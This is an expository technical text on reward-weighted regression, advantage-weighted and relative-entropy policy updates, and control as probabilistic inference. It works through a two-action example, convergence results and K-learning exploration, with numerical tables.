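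The rewards in this problem are costs with no upper limit, so they can't serve directly as weights. Peters and Schaal gave an action with cost $c$ the weight $\tau e^{-\tau c}$ and reset $\tau$ after every round to 1 divided by the weighted average cost. As the costs fall, the weights concentrate on the actions with the lowest costs. In a one-dimensional test this adjustment made learning four times faster. They also believed it left the best policy unchanged, which is wrong when rewards are noisy, because exponentiating realised rewards creates a preference for risk.

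### The exact update

If the policy can represent any distribution over outputs, the refit reproduces the weights exactly, and the new probability of an output is its old probability times its reward divided by the average reward. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, give the version for problems with many steps. Let the action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, and let the state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the average of $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ over the policy's own actions. Then

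$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s) = \pi_n(a \mid s)\, \frac{Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)}{V^{\pi_n}(s)}.$$

An action whose value is 10% above the state's average becomes 10% more likely.

Štrupl and colleagues also show directly how much this helps. Suppose the learner uses the new policy for one action and the old policy after that. Its expected return changes by

$$\sum_a \pi_{n+1}(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi_n}(s,a) - V^{\pi_n}(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[Q]} - \mathbb{E}[Q] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V^{\pi_n}(s)},$$

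where the averages are over the old policy's actions. A variance can't be negative, and applying the same argument at each later step shows that the new policy is at least as good from every state. Improvement at a state continues as long as the policy still takes actions of different value there.

In a typical hundred runs of the two-action example, the safe action gets a total weight of $50 \times 0.7 = 35$ and the gamble gets 20, all of it from the winning runs. The refit sets $q$ to $35/55 = 0.636$, and the return rises from 0.55 to 0.591. The formula gives the same increase, since the variance of the two action values is 0.0225, and dividing that by 0.55 gives 0.041. Luck does not distort the refit here because the weights are proportional to the rewards, so the gamble's payoff of 1, which arrives 40% of the time, counts as 0.4 on average.

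Each round multiplies the odds of playing safe by $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$. The probability of playing safe reaches 0.943 after five rounds and 0.996 after ten, which gives returns of 0.683 and 0.699. Imitation without the weights keeps the probability at 0.5, so the weights account for all of the improvement.

This progress requires fresh data, because the second factor of 1.75 comes from weighting data that the improved policy produced. If the learner keeps refitting the original hundred runs with the same weights, it gets 0.636 every time. One round of reward-weighted regression on a fixed dataset is better than imitation, but it goes less than a third of the way from 0.5 to 1.

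Small batches can also eliminate an action permanently, because the update multiplies probabilities and a probability that reaches zero stays at zero. If the learner in the example fits its policy to only four runs, there is about a 5% chance that all four are gambles and at least one wins, in which case maximum likelihood sets $q$ to 0.

Rewards of zero can have the same effect even with unlimited data. Suppose a corridor leads to a room with a prize, and the current policy never picks up the prize. Entering the corridor then has an action value of zero, so the update eliminates that action before the policy has learned to pick up the prize. If every reward is strictly positive, an exact update cannot eliminate an action this way.

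### Why the zero point of reward matters

In a one-step problem, adding a constant to every reward raises every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Williams's expected gradient doesn't change either. But reward-weighted regression depends on the ratios of rewards, and adding a positive constant brings those ratios closer to 1. Adding 1 to every reward in the example gives average rewards of 1.7 and 1.4, so the odds of playing safe grow by a factor of only 1.21 per round. Adding 10 reduces the factor to 1.03.

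| Rounds | Original rewards | 1 added to every reward | 10 added to every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.548 | 0.507 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.875 | 0.571 |

The entries are probabilities of playing safe. All three columns eventually approach 1, but with a poorly chosen zero point, the method may look as if it barely works after ten rounds.

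*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains what the constant does. If $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data, adding $k$ to every reward adds $k\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$ to the loss, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the new policy $\pi$. This penalizes $\pi$ for moving away from $\mu$. The penalty's gradient is zero when $\pi = \mu$, but it affects the update once the two differ, as happens in every round of reward-weighted regression.

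Subtracting a constant does the opposite and speeds learning up, within limits. Subtracting 0.4 from every reward in the example gives the gamble an average weight of zero, and an exact refit reaches $q = 1$ in one round. But to choose that constant, the learner would have to know the value of the worse action. Subtracting 0.55 makes the gamble's average weight negative, and then the weighted log-likelihood has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the gamble's probability approaches zero. Here that favors the better action, but it can also favor the worse one. If the learner subtracts each batch's own average reward, and the gambles in one batch win more than 70% of the time, the safe action gets the negative weight and its probability is pushed toward zero.

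Le Roux and colleagues observed this kind of instability when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on old responses with positive and negative rewards. Without a correction for the age of the data, Williams's update substantially reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems as the model moved away from the policy that had generated the responses. Dropping the negatively rewarded responses makes the objective bounded again, but the model then learns nothing from mistakes.

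### Exponentiated advantages

*Relative Entropy Policy Search*, by Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), addresses the size of the update directly. They were concerned that a policy which moves too quickly towards the best observed actions loses information about the alternatives and settles on a poor solution. They therefore maximise expected reward subject to a limit $\epsilon$ on the KL divergence between the new policy's behaviour and the data. For a single state the problem is

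$$\max_\pi\ \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) \le \epsilon.$$

Attach a multiplier $\eta$ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero. The logarithm of $\pi(a)/\mu(a)$ must then equal $r(a)/\eta$ plus a constant, which means that

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\mu(a)\, e^{r(a)/\eta}}{\sum_b \mu(b)\, e^{r(b)/\eta}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the temperature. For a given $\epsilon$, it is the value that minimises the convex function $\eta\,\epsilon + \eta \log \sum_a \mu(a)\, e^{r(a)/\eta}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and exact average rewards, the temperature in the two-action example is about 0.32, and one update raises the probability of playing safe to about 0.72.

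Adding a constant to every reward now multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so it has no effect. At a fixed temperature, the scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling them all has the same effect as halving $\eta$. If $\epsilon$ determines the temperature, neither adding a constant nor rescaling the rewards affects the policy. With the original linear weights, adding a constant changes the result but rescaling does not.

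The advantage of an action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. The linear update weights actions by $Q/V$, which equals $1 + A/V$. When advantages are small, the exponential weight $e^{A/\eta}$ is approximately $1 + A/\eta$, so reward-weighted regression behaves like the exponential method with a temperature of $V(s)$. Adding a positive constant to the rewards raises this temperature and slows learning.

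For problems with many steps, Peters and colleagues replace the reward in the exponent with the Bellman error, which is the reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Their method beat two kinds of policy gradient on three small chain problems, in which the learner had to pass up small immediate rewards to reach larger ones. It also learned faster than SARSA, a standard value-learning method, at driving an underpowered car out of a valley. In simulated table tennis, where the learner chose among ready-made strokes, the result depended heavily on the starting policy. With a starting policy that succeeded about 24% of the time, the method could stall at 39%, the kind of premature convergence that the constraint was meant to prevent. A better starting policy led to success rates of up to 59%.

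Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, made the approach work with neural networks using two regressions. One fits a value function $V(s)$ to the observed returns, and the other fits the policy by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(\mathcal{R}_{s,a} - V(s)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{s,a}$ is the return that followed the action, $\beta$ is a fixed temperature, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a buffer of recent experience. They derive it from a constrained problem like the one above, with the expected improvement over the data in place of expected reward. Both directions of KL divergence appear in the derivation. Reverse KL limits how far the ideal new policy may go from the data, and forward KL then fits a network to that ideal policy.

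Subtracting $V(s)$ puts the weights from different states on a comparable scale. This is necessary because the weighted loss leaves out the normalising sum for each state, and dividing by that sum would have cancelled any constant. If two states have values of 10 and 0 and the temperature is 1, then without the baseline, examples from the first state receive about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as much weight as examples from the second. A network with limited capacity would learn the first state and ignore the second, where the policy may have more room to improve.

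Peng and colleagues found that performance dropped noticeably when they removed the baseline or trained only on data from the latest policy. Their buffer held 50,000 samples and received about 2,000 new ones per round, so it covered roughly the last 25 policies. Smaller buffers made training unstable. Larger ones made it steadier but slower, because each update stays close to the buffer's average behaviour, which changes slowly when the buffer is large. Peng and colleagues also capped the exponential weights so that an occasional huge one could not dominate an update.

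The main comparison used simulated bodies that learn to run or hop. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, and SAC is an off-policy method that learns action values. The table shows final returns averaged over five runs.

| Task | Reward-weighted regression | PPO | SAC | Advantage-weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 1,161 | 5,909 | 5,067 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 4,920 | 9,297 | 9,136 |
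| Hopper | 605 | 1,391 | 2,769 | 3,405 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 695 | 8,048 | 4,996 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 2,617 | 5,805 | 5,813 |

This was a good result in 2019 for a method built entirely from regressions, although SAC needed less data and scored much higher on the humanoid. The poor scores of reward-weighted regression, the older method, should not count against the EM argument, which applies to exact updates and has little bearing on a neural network trained on small batches. Reward-weighted regression did match PPO on a different task, imitating the recorded motion of a dog.

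Peng and colleagues also trained on fixed datasets of a million steps and obtained policies about as good as the ones that had produced the data, or better. Methods that learn action values often fail in this setting because they overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. Weighted regression avoids this problem by fitting only recorded actions. In the two-action example with exact advantages, one fit to the original data multiplies the odds of playing safe by $e^{0.3/\beta}$, which is about 20 at $\beta = 0.1$. A low temperature can thus achieve in one round what linear weights need several fresh datasets to do. But the method usually has to use noisy returns instead of exact advantages, and exponentiating those returns brings back the preference for risk.

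The method is still in use. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a robot system that placed first online and second offline in a garment-handling competition. The system applies the exponential weights by changing how often it samples each example during training. This is equivalent on average to weighting the loss, but it loads fewer images that would have little effect on training. Parts of the network that predict other things, such as whether a fold will succeed, need a correction that undoes this reweighting, because they are meant to predict the true frequencies in the data.

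### Convergence, and what breaks it

A return that never falls may still stop short of the best one. EM in general can get stuck at a local optimum or a saddle point, and until 2021 nobody had shown when reward-weighted regression reaches the best policy. Štrupl and colleagues proved that it does under the following assumptions:

- The states and actions form compact sets, such as finite lists or closed, bounded ranges, and the rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously.
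- Every reward is strictly positive, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The starting policy is continuous in the actions and gives each of them positive probability.
- Every update uses the exact values of the current policy, and the policy can represent any distribution over actions.

The values rise with every round and cannot exceed a fixed limit, so they converge. If one action is best under the limiting values and another is worse, each round multiplies the odds of the first against the second by the ratio of their current values. That ratio eventually stays above some number greater than 1, so the worse action's probability shrinks geometrically. In the limit, the policy takes only actions that are best according to its own values, which is the condition for an optimal policy.

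With finitely many states and actions, the remaining error shrinks at least geometrically. In the two-action example, it is eventually multiplied by $0.4/0.7 \approx 0.57$ each round. Convergence can be much slower with continuous actions, because some actions are always almost as good as the best. Štrupl and colleagues give an example in which the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1 and action $a$ is worth $1 + a$. Starting from a uniform policy, the gap to the best value is 0.5 at first, 0.17 after ten rounds and 0.02 after a hundred. They also ran the exact update on a small maze with four rooms, where it converged smoothly from 100 random starting policies. Every step that did not reach the goal earned a reward of 0.001 to keep the rewards positive.

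None of this carries over automatically to neural networks. If a policy can't represent the reweighted distribution, training can only find the nearest fit. The EM bound still guarantees that the expected return won't fall if the averages are exact, but the policy may converge to a suboptimal solution. Suppose a policy chooses the two words of a place name independently and earns 1 for "New York", 3 for "Los Angeles" and nothing for a mixed-up name. It starts by choosing "New" and "York" with probability 0.8 each. "New York" then has a probability of 0.64 and "Los Angeles" only 0.04, so their weights are 0.64 and 0.12. The refit raises the probabilities of "New" and "York" to 0.84, and the expected reward rises from 0.76 to 0.78. Later rounds keep raising these probabilities until the policy always produces "New York" and earns 1. A policy with a separate probability for each whole name would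 triple the odds of "Los Angeles" over "New York" in every round and end up earning 3. Štrupl and colleagues expect that convergence to a local optimum is the most anyone can prove for approximate policies.

Reusing old data removes even the guarantee that the return won't fall. Suppose half the buffer in the two-action example comes from an old policy with $q = 0.5$ and half from the latest policy, with $q = 0.9$. The buffer then contains the safe action 70% of the time. Linear weighting multiplies the odds of playing safe by 1.75, which gives a new policy with $q = 0.80$ and a return of 0.64. That is better than the buffer's average of 0.61 but worse than the latest policy's 0.67. The derivation by Peng and colleagues also concerns improvement over the average of the policies in the buffer. In problems with many steps, old returns also reflect what an old policy did later in the run, so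 they can understate the value of an action that the current policy would follow up better. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each example's weight by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies. But the ratios multiply over a long run, so a few examples can end up with most of the weight.

Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, later applied the EM argument to language models that write out their reasoning. Xu derives the same bound and proves that expected reward cannot fall if the reweighting is exact and each refit improves the bound. The algorithm that Xu tested takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers and subtracts the batch's average reward from every weight. This gives below-average answers negative weights, which the theorem does not allow, so the proof does not apply to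 the algorithm. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the algorithm scored 88.8% on a set of school mathematics problems and 74.2% on a harder set, compared with 86.7% and 73.0% for GRPO, a common policy-gradient method. With a 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO was slightly ahead on the harder set.

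## Control as probabilistic inference, 2005 to 2023

The exponential weights $e^{r/\eta}$ in relative entropy policy search came from a limit on how far a policy could move from its data. Control theorists derived the same weights by treating the exponential of a reward as a probability. They assume that a run went well and infer which actions probably led to it. Choosing an action is then the same kind of calculation as inferring a disease from a symptom.

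### From Kalman to maximum causal entropy

Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman noticed that two quite different engineering problems have the same solution. In the estimation problem, a quantity drifts at random with variance $w$ per step, and an instrument measures it with error variance $v$. In the control problem, a controller pays $wx^2$ per step for being at distance $x$ from a target and $vu^2$ for moving by $u$. Let $P$ be the variance of the estimate just before a measurement or, in the control problem, the future cost of standing at distance 1. Both follow the rule

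$$P \ \leftarrow\ w + P - \frac{P^2}{P+v}.$$

With $w = v = 1$, both converge to about 1.62. The estimator applies the rule forwards in time, and the controller applies it backwards from the last step.

This match depends on linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. In *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), Todorov extended the match to non-linear systems by relating exponentiated costs to probabilities, but found that only some control problems have a matching estimation problem. In *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (2024), Kim and Mehta still describe the duality as incomplete for hidden Markov models, in which an observer sees the state only through noisy signals.

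The modern line of work began with Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005). The equation for the lowest achievable cost in a noisy system is usually non-linear and hard to solve. Kappen found a class of problems in which taking the exponential of minus the cost makes the equation linear. One can then estimate the solution by simulating the system without control and averaging $e^{-\text{cost}/\lambda}$ over the random paths, where $\lambda$ depends on the noise. Kappen also found a critical noise level at which the best behaviour changes qualitatively. For example, a controller with two equally good targets may do best to aim between them while a lot of noise lies ahead, and commit to one only near the end. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces the method back to work on quantum mechanics.

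Todorov studied a related class in which the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. It pays a cost $C(\tau)$ for the resulting trajectory, plus the KL divergence from $p_0$, the system's behaviour without control. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, rewrote the whole objective as a single divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[C(\tau)] + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{Z}\, p_0\, e^{-C}\right) - \log Z,$$

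where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best choice is therefore $p \propto p_0 e^{-C}$, and existing software for approximate inference can compute it. They did so for a block-stacking task and for a cooperative game with instances too complex for exact computation. This controller really can change the odds of what happens next, if it pays the price. Most controllers can't, which causes trouble later.

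Toussaint and Storkey's *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (2006) used expectation-maximisation to compute optimal policies. *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDP's* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006) gives a version that preserves expected return exactly. This version scales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so that each can serve as the probability of a "success". It draws the length of the run at random, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$ for length $T$, and counts only the final reward. The probability of success is then $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$, so the policy most likely to succeed also has the highest expected return. In the two-action example, one round of this procedure gives $q = 0.636$, as reward-weighted regression did, and repeating it with the updated policy makes $q$ converge to 1.

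Brian Ziebart's principle of maximum causal entropy, which he set out in full in 2010, addresses the reverse problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. It selects the most random policy consistent with the observations. "Causal" means that each action may depend on past events but not on future chance events.

### The optimality variable

Levine's 2018 tutorial gathered these strands into the version that most later work uses. It adds to every step a variable $\mathcal{O}_t$, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal", and sets its probability to

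$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{r(s_t,a_t)/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the temperature. The name is slightly misleading, because an optimal step in this sense need not be the best one available. It is a step that passed a random test which higher rewards make easier to pass. The exponential is convenient because the probability of passing at every step is a product, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of the summed reward. For this to be a probability, rewards can't be positive, but one can subtract the largest possible reward from all of them without changing the result.

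Suppose now that every step was optimal. If actions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a trajectory:

$$p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O}_{1:T} = 1) \ \propto\ \Big[p(s_1) \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big] \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha} \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the environment produces these states in response to these actions, and the exponential gives more weight to trajectories with higher total reward.

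To extract a policy, Levine computes "backward messages". The message $m_t(s,a)$ is the probability that every step from $t$ onwards is optimal, given that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$. At the last step it is $e^{r/\alpha}$. Earlier messages follow from later ones:

$$m_t(s,a) = e^{r(s,a)/\alpha} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, m_{t+1}(s'),$$

where $m_{t+1}(s')$ is the average of $m_{t+1}(s',a')$ over actions. The policy chooses each action in proportion to its message.

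Taking logarithms turns the messages into values. Let $Q(s,a) = \alpha \log m(s,a)$. Leaving out a constant that comes from the uniform choice of actions, the state value and the policy are

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha}.$$

$V$ is a "soft" maximum of the action values. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the soft value is 1.001 at a temperature of 0.2 and 1.31 at 1. If both are worth 1, the soft value is 1.14 at a temperature of 0.2, so a state with two good options has a higher value than a state with one.

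### Reward plus entropy in a deterministic world

If every action leads to one certain next state, the sum in the message has a single term and its logarithm is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s').$$

This is the standard Bellman equation for optimal action values, except that $V$ is a soft maximum over the action values instead of their maximum.

To find out what the resulting policy optimises, consider any policy $\pi$ and the reverse KL divergence from its trajectories to the posterior. Both distributions contain the same transition probabilities, so these cancel, leaving

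$$\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O}_{1:T}=1)\big) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

The average of $-\log \pi$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising expected reward plus $\alpha$ times entropy, which is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In a deterministic environment, some policy reproduces the posterior exactly and brings the divergence to zero, so the posterior over actions is the exact solution.

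The entropy term changes the best policy. Given a choice between guaranteed rewards of 0.7 and 0.4 at a temperature of 0.2, the best policy chooses the smaller reward 18% of the time. This share approaches zero as the temperature does, and in the limit the policy maximises expected reward alone.

A policy-gradient learner can optimize the combined objective by adding $-\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ to each reward. This term depends on the policy's parameters, like the calibration reward of Gan and colleagues, but here the learner can treat it as a constant in the update without biasing the gradient, because the neglected term is the average of $\nabla \log \pi$, which is zero.

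### Conditioning on good luck

Exact inference goes wrong when the dynamics are random, because conditioning on every step having been optimal changes the probabilities of both the actions and the chance events that followed them. A gambler who learns that the evening went well will conclude that they probably placed bets and that the bets probably won.

The two-action example fits the framework if the gamble leads at random to a winning or a losing state and the reward depends on that state. If 1 is subtracted from every reward and the temperature is 0.2, a winning gamble is optimal with probability 1, a safe action with probability 0.223, and a losing gamble with probability 0.007. In the typical hundred runs, conditioning on optimality keeps 11.2 of the 50 safe runs, all 20 wins and 0.2 of the 30 losses. Safe actions make up 11.2 of the remaining 31.4 runs, so $q = 0.356$. The resulting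 policy chooses the gamble more often than the safe action and has an expected reward of 0.507, less than the 0.55 from plain imitation on the same data.

Advantage-weighted regression at the same temperature would also give 0.356 if it used the realised rewards, since it weights the same runs by the same exponentials. This explains the preference for risk that noisy returns give that method. (Conditioning on an observed return, in place of this event, also raises the problem of luck.)

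For problems with many steps, the logarithm of the message is now

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')/\alpha}\big].$$

Levine points out that a single very good outcome can dominate this average, even when terrible outcomes are also likely. By this formula, the gamble in the example has a value of $0.2 \log(0.4 e^5 + 0.6) = 0.82$, which is higher than the 0.7 for playing safe, even though the gamble's true average is 0.4.

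In an appendix to *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) give a decomposition that helps explain the 0.82. They split the objective into expected reward, a penalty for actions that depart from the prior, and a penalty for transitions that depart from the true dynamics. Exact inference can alter the transitions, subject to the last penalty. In the example, it raises the gamble's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.99. The KL divergence between those odds is 0.86, which gives a penalty of 0.17 at a temperature of 0.2, while the expected reward rises by 0.59. The formula is correct for Todorov's problems, where the controller sets the transition probabilities, but in the example the odds are fixed.

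Control engineers already knew this objective as risk-sensitive control, a connection Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021) draw in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*. Risk-sensitive control optimises the logarithm of an average exponential, and the sign of its scaling parameter determines whether the controller seeks or avoids risk. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls the problem "optimistic inference".

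### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's correction is to give up exact inference and search only among distributions that a policy could actually produce:

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The transition probabilities in $q$ are the true ones, and only $\pi$ can vary. This is variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a restricted family. Jensen's inequality, the tool behind the bound for reward-weighted regression, gives

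$$\log p(\mathcal{O}_{1:T} = 1) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\log \frac{p(\tau, \mathcal{O}_{1:T}=1)}{q(\tau)}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t \tfrac{1}{\alpha} r(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

The transition terms cancel again, this time because $q$ is defined to use the true dynamics. Multiplying by $\alpha$ recovers expected reward plus entropy, now for stochastic environments.

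One solves this backwards from the last step. For a given state, the part of the objective that depends on the final action is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[r(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = V(s) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\big\|\, e^{(r(s,\cdot) - V(s))/\alpha}\big),$$

with $V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, which determines the policy and leaves a value of $V(s)$. At the step before, the agent adds the average of this value over the possible next states, so that

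$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The soft maximum over actions remains, but the average over chance events is now an ordinary one.

In the example, the gamble's value is again 0.4. The odds of playing safe are $e^{(0.7-0.4)/0.2} = 4.48$, so $q = 0.818$ and the return is 0.645.

The values 0.356 and 0.818 also correspond to the two directions of KL divergence. Suppose we keep the gamble's odds at their true values and fit a policy to the same posterior. Minimizing forward KL fits the policy to the actions in the posterior, where nearly all gambles win, and gives 0.356. Minimizing reverse KL averages over runs that the policy would really produce, where 60% of gambles lose, and gives 0.818. Weighted imitation on recorded outcomes uses forward KL, so lucky outcomes in the data skew the policy. The variational method avoids this, but it needs either the policy's own experience or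 estimates of average values.

| Temperature | Exact conditioning: probability of safe | Return | Fixed dynamics: probability of safe | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.544 | 0.563 | 0.574 | 0.572 |
| 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.560 | 0.646 | 0.594 |
| 0.2 | 0.356 | 0.507 | 0.818 | 0.645 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.433 | 0.953 | 0.686 |
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.402 | 0.998 | 0.699 |

As the temperature falls, the two methods move towards opposite actions. Exact conditioning favors the gamble at any temperature below about 0.36, and it never chooses the safe action more than 55% of the time at any temperature. With the dynamics fixed, the policy does not reach $q = 1$ at any positive temperature, but it approaches $q = 1$ as the temperature falls.

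The corrected objective became the basis of several widely used algorithms, including SAC, the off-policy method in Peng and colleagues' comparison. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, the main advantage of the inference approach is that a learner can use data from other policies without importance sampling, whose ratios can become very noisy. The prior over actions need not be uniform, and when it is a pretrained language model, the same formula describes reward training with a KL penalty.

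Applying inference to whole policies also removes the effect of luck. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) weights each deterministic policy by its expected return, so a lucky outcome can't raise a policy's weight. With exponential weights and a temperature of 0.2, this also gives 0.818 in the two-action example. Over longer runs the methods differ, because maximum-entropy learning randomises afresh at each step as part of an objective that includes entropy, while any randomness in policy inference reflects uncertainty about which complete policy is best.

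### What the posterior leaves out

So far the agent has known the average rewards and transition probabilities, but in reinforcement learning it usually has to learn them. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argued that the popular framework ignores this uncertainty. In practice, the framework replaces unknown rewards with their current average estimates and computes a "posterior" as if those estimates were exact. This posterior may not resemble the probability, given the data so far, that an action is the best one.

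Their counterexample has one state and $N$ actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or $-2$ every time, and the agent initially considers the two cases equally likely. The other actions give slightly less than 1, say 0.999. A sensible agent with many rounds ahead tries action 2 once. If the reward is 2, the agent keeps choosing action 2. Otherwise it switches to action 1, having lost 3 relative to the best choice. That loss occurs half the time, so the expected regret is 1.5, and no method can do better on average.

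Soft Q-learning, which applies the framework to estimated rewards, uses only action 2's average reward, which is 0. With ten actions and a temperature of 0.2, it chooses action 2 about once in 1,300 rounds, and even less often at lower temperatures. The best setting is an extremely high temperature, at which the agent chooses almost uniformly, but regret still grows in proportion to the number of actions. The added entropy produces exploration but spreads it over every action, even though there is nothing to learn about nine of them.

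Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does much better. Before each episode, it draws one possible environment from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were real. Here it tries action 2 in half of the first rounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues calculate an expected regret of 2.

### K-learning

The repair that O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend is K-learning, which O'Donoghue had introduced in 2018. It keeps the exponential, but applies it to an action's unknown true value $Q^\star(s,a)$ and then averages over the agent's beliefs about that value:

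$$\pi(a \mid s) \ \propto\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{beliefs}}\big[e^{Q^\star(s,a)/\alpha}\big].$$

For action 2 in the counterexample, this average is $\tfrac12 e^{2/\alpha} + \tfrac12 e^{-2/\alpha}$. With ten actions and a temperature of 0.2, it is about 11,000, while the other nine actions add up to 1,330, so K-learning tries action 2 with probability 0.89. O'Donoghue and colleagues report a regret of at most 2.2 for their version of the problem, in which they set the temperature by minimising an upper bound on the expected best value. Trying action 2 once removes the uncertainty, and the same rule then lowers the temperature to zero, so the agent always takes the better action.

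Exact conditioning also preferred the gamble because of an average of exponentials, but that average was over chance outcomes, while this one is over the agent's uncertainty about a fixed reward. Optimism is a mistake in the two-action example because the gamble's outcome is drawn anew each time, so an agent that counts on winning will lose 60% of the time for as long as it plays. In the ten-action example, the agent learns an action's reward by trying it, so optimism is useful: it leads to at most one bad round and may help the agent find a better action to use from then on.

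For longer problems, computing these averages exactly is difficult. K-learning substitutes an upper bound, in which each action receives a bonus that falls in proportion to the number of times the agent has tried it:

$$K(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\alpha\, n(s,a)} + \sum_{s'} \bar p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^K(s').$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar p$ are the average reward and transition probabilities under current beliefs, $n$ is the count, $\sigma$ is a constant, and $V^K$ is the soft maximum of $K$. Apart from the bonus and a schedule for the temperature, this is soft Q-learning. O'Donoghue and colleagues also prove that

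$$V^K(s) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[V^\star(s)] + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^\star(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^K(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $p^\star(a \mid s)$ is the true probability, under the agent's beliefs, that action $a$ is best, and $V^\star$ is the value of the best policy. Because the divergence is forward KL, an agent using this method can't permanently rule out an action that might be best. Reverse KL would allow it to.

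O'Donoghue and colleagues tested exploration on DeepSea, a grid of $N$ rows in which the agent moves down one row per step and chooses left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. An agent that chooses at random does this on average once in $2^N$ episodes, or about once in a million for 20 rows. Learning time for soft Q-learning grew rapidly with the size of the grid, whereas K-learning and Thompson sampling performed well on large grids. The same pattern held when small neural networks replaced the tables of values. In a broader set of tests, soft Q-learning was clearly worse on exploration tasks. It also did worse on some basic tasks, which O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute to a temperature chosen to suit DeepSea.

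### The probability of being on the optimal path

A correct posterior can still lead to poor exploration if the agent uses it one step at a time. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, show this with a chain of $L$ states. At each state the agent can leave with zero reward or take a small negative reward to move right. The reward at the last state is either 1 or $-1$, with equal probability, and stays the same in every episode.

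The best policy is either to leave immediately or to go all the way, so the probability that moving right is optimal is one half at every state in the chain. An agent that follows these correct probabilities moves right half the time at each state. With 20 states, it needs about half a million episodes to reach the end, no better than soft Q-learning. It typically goes part of the way and then leaves, which no optimal policy would do.

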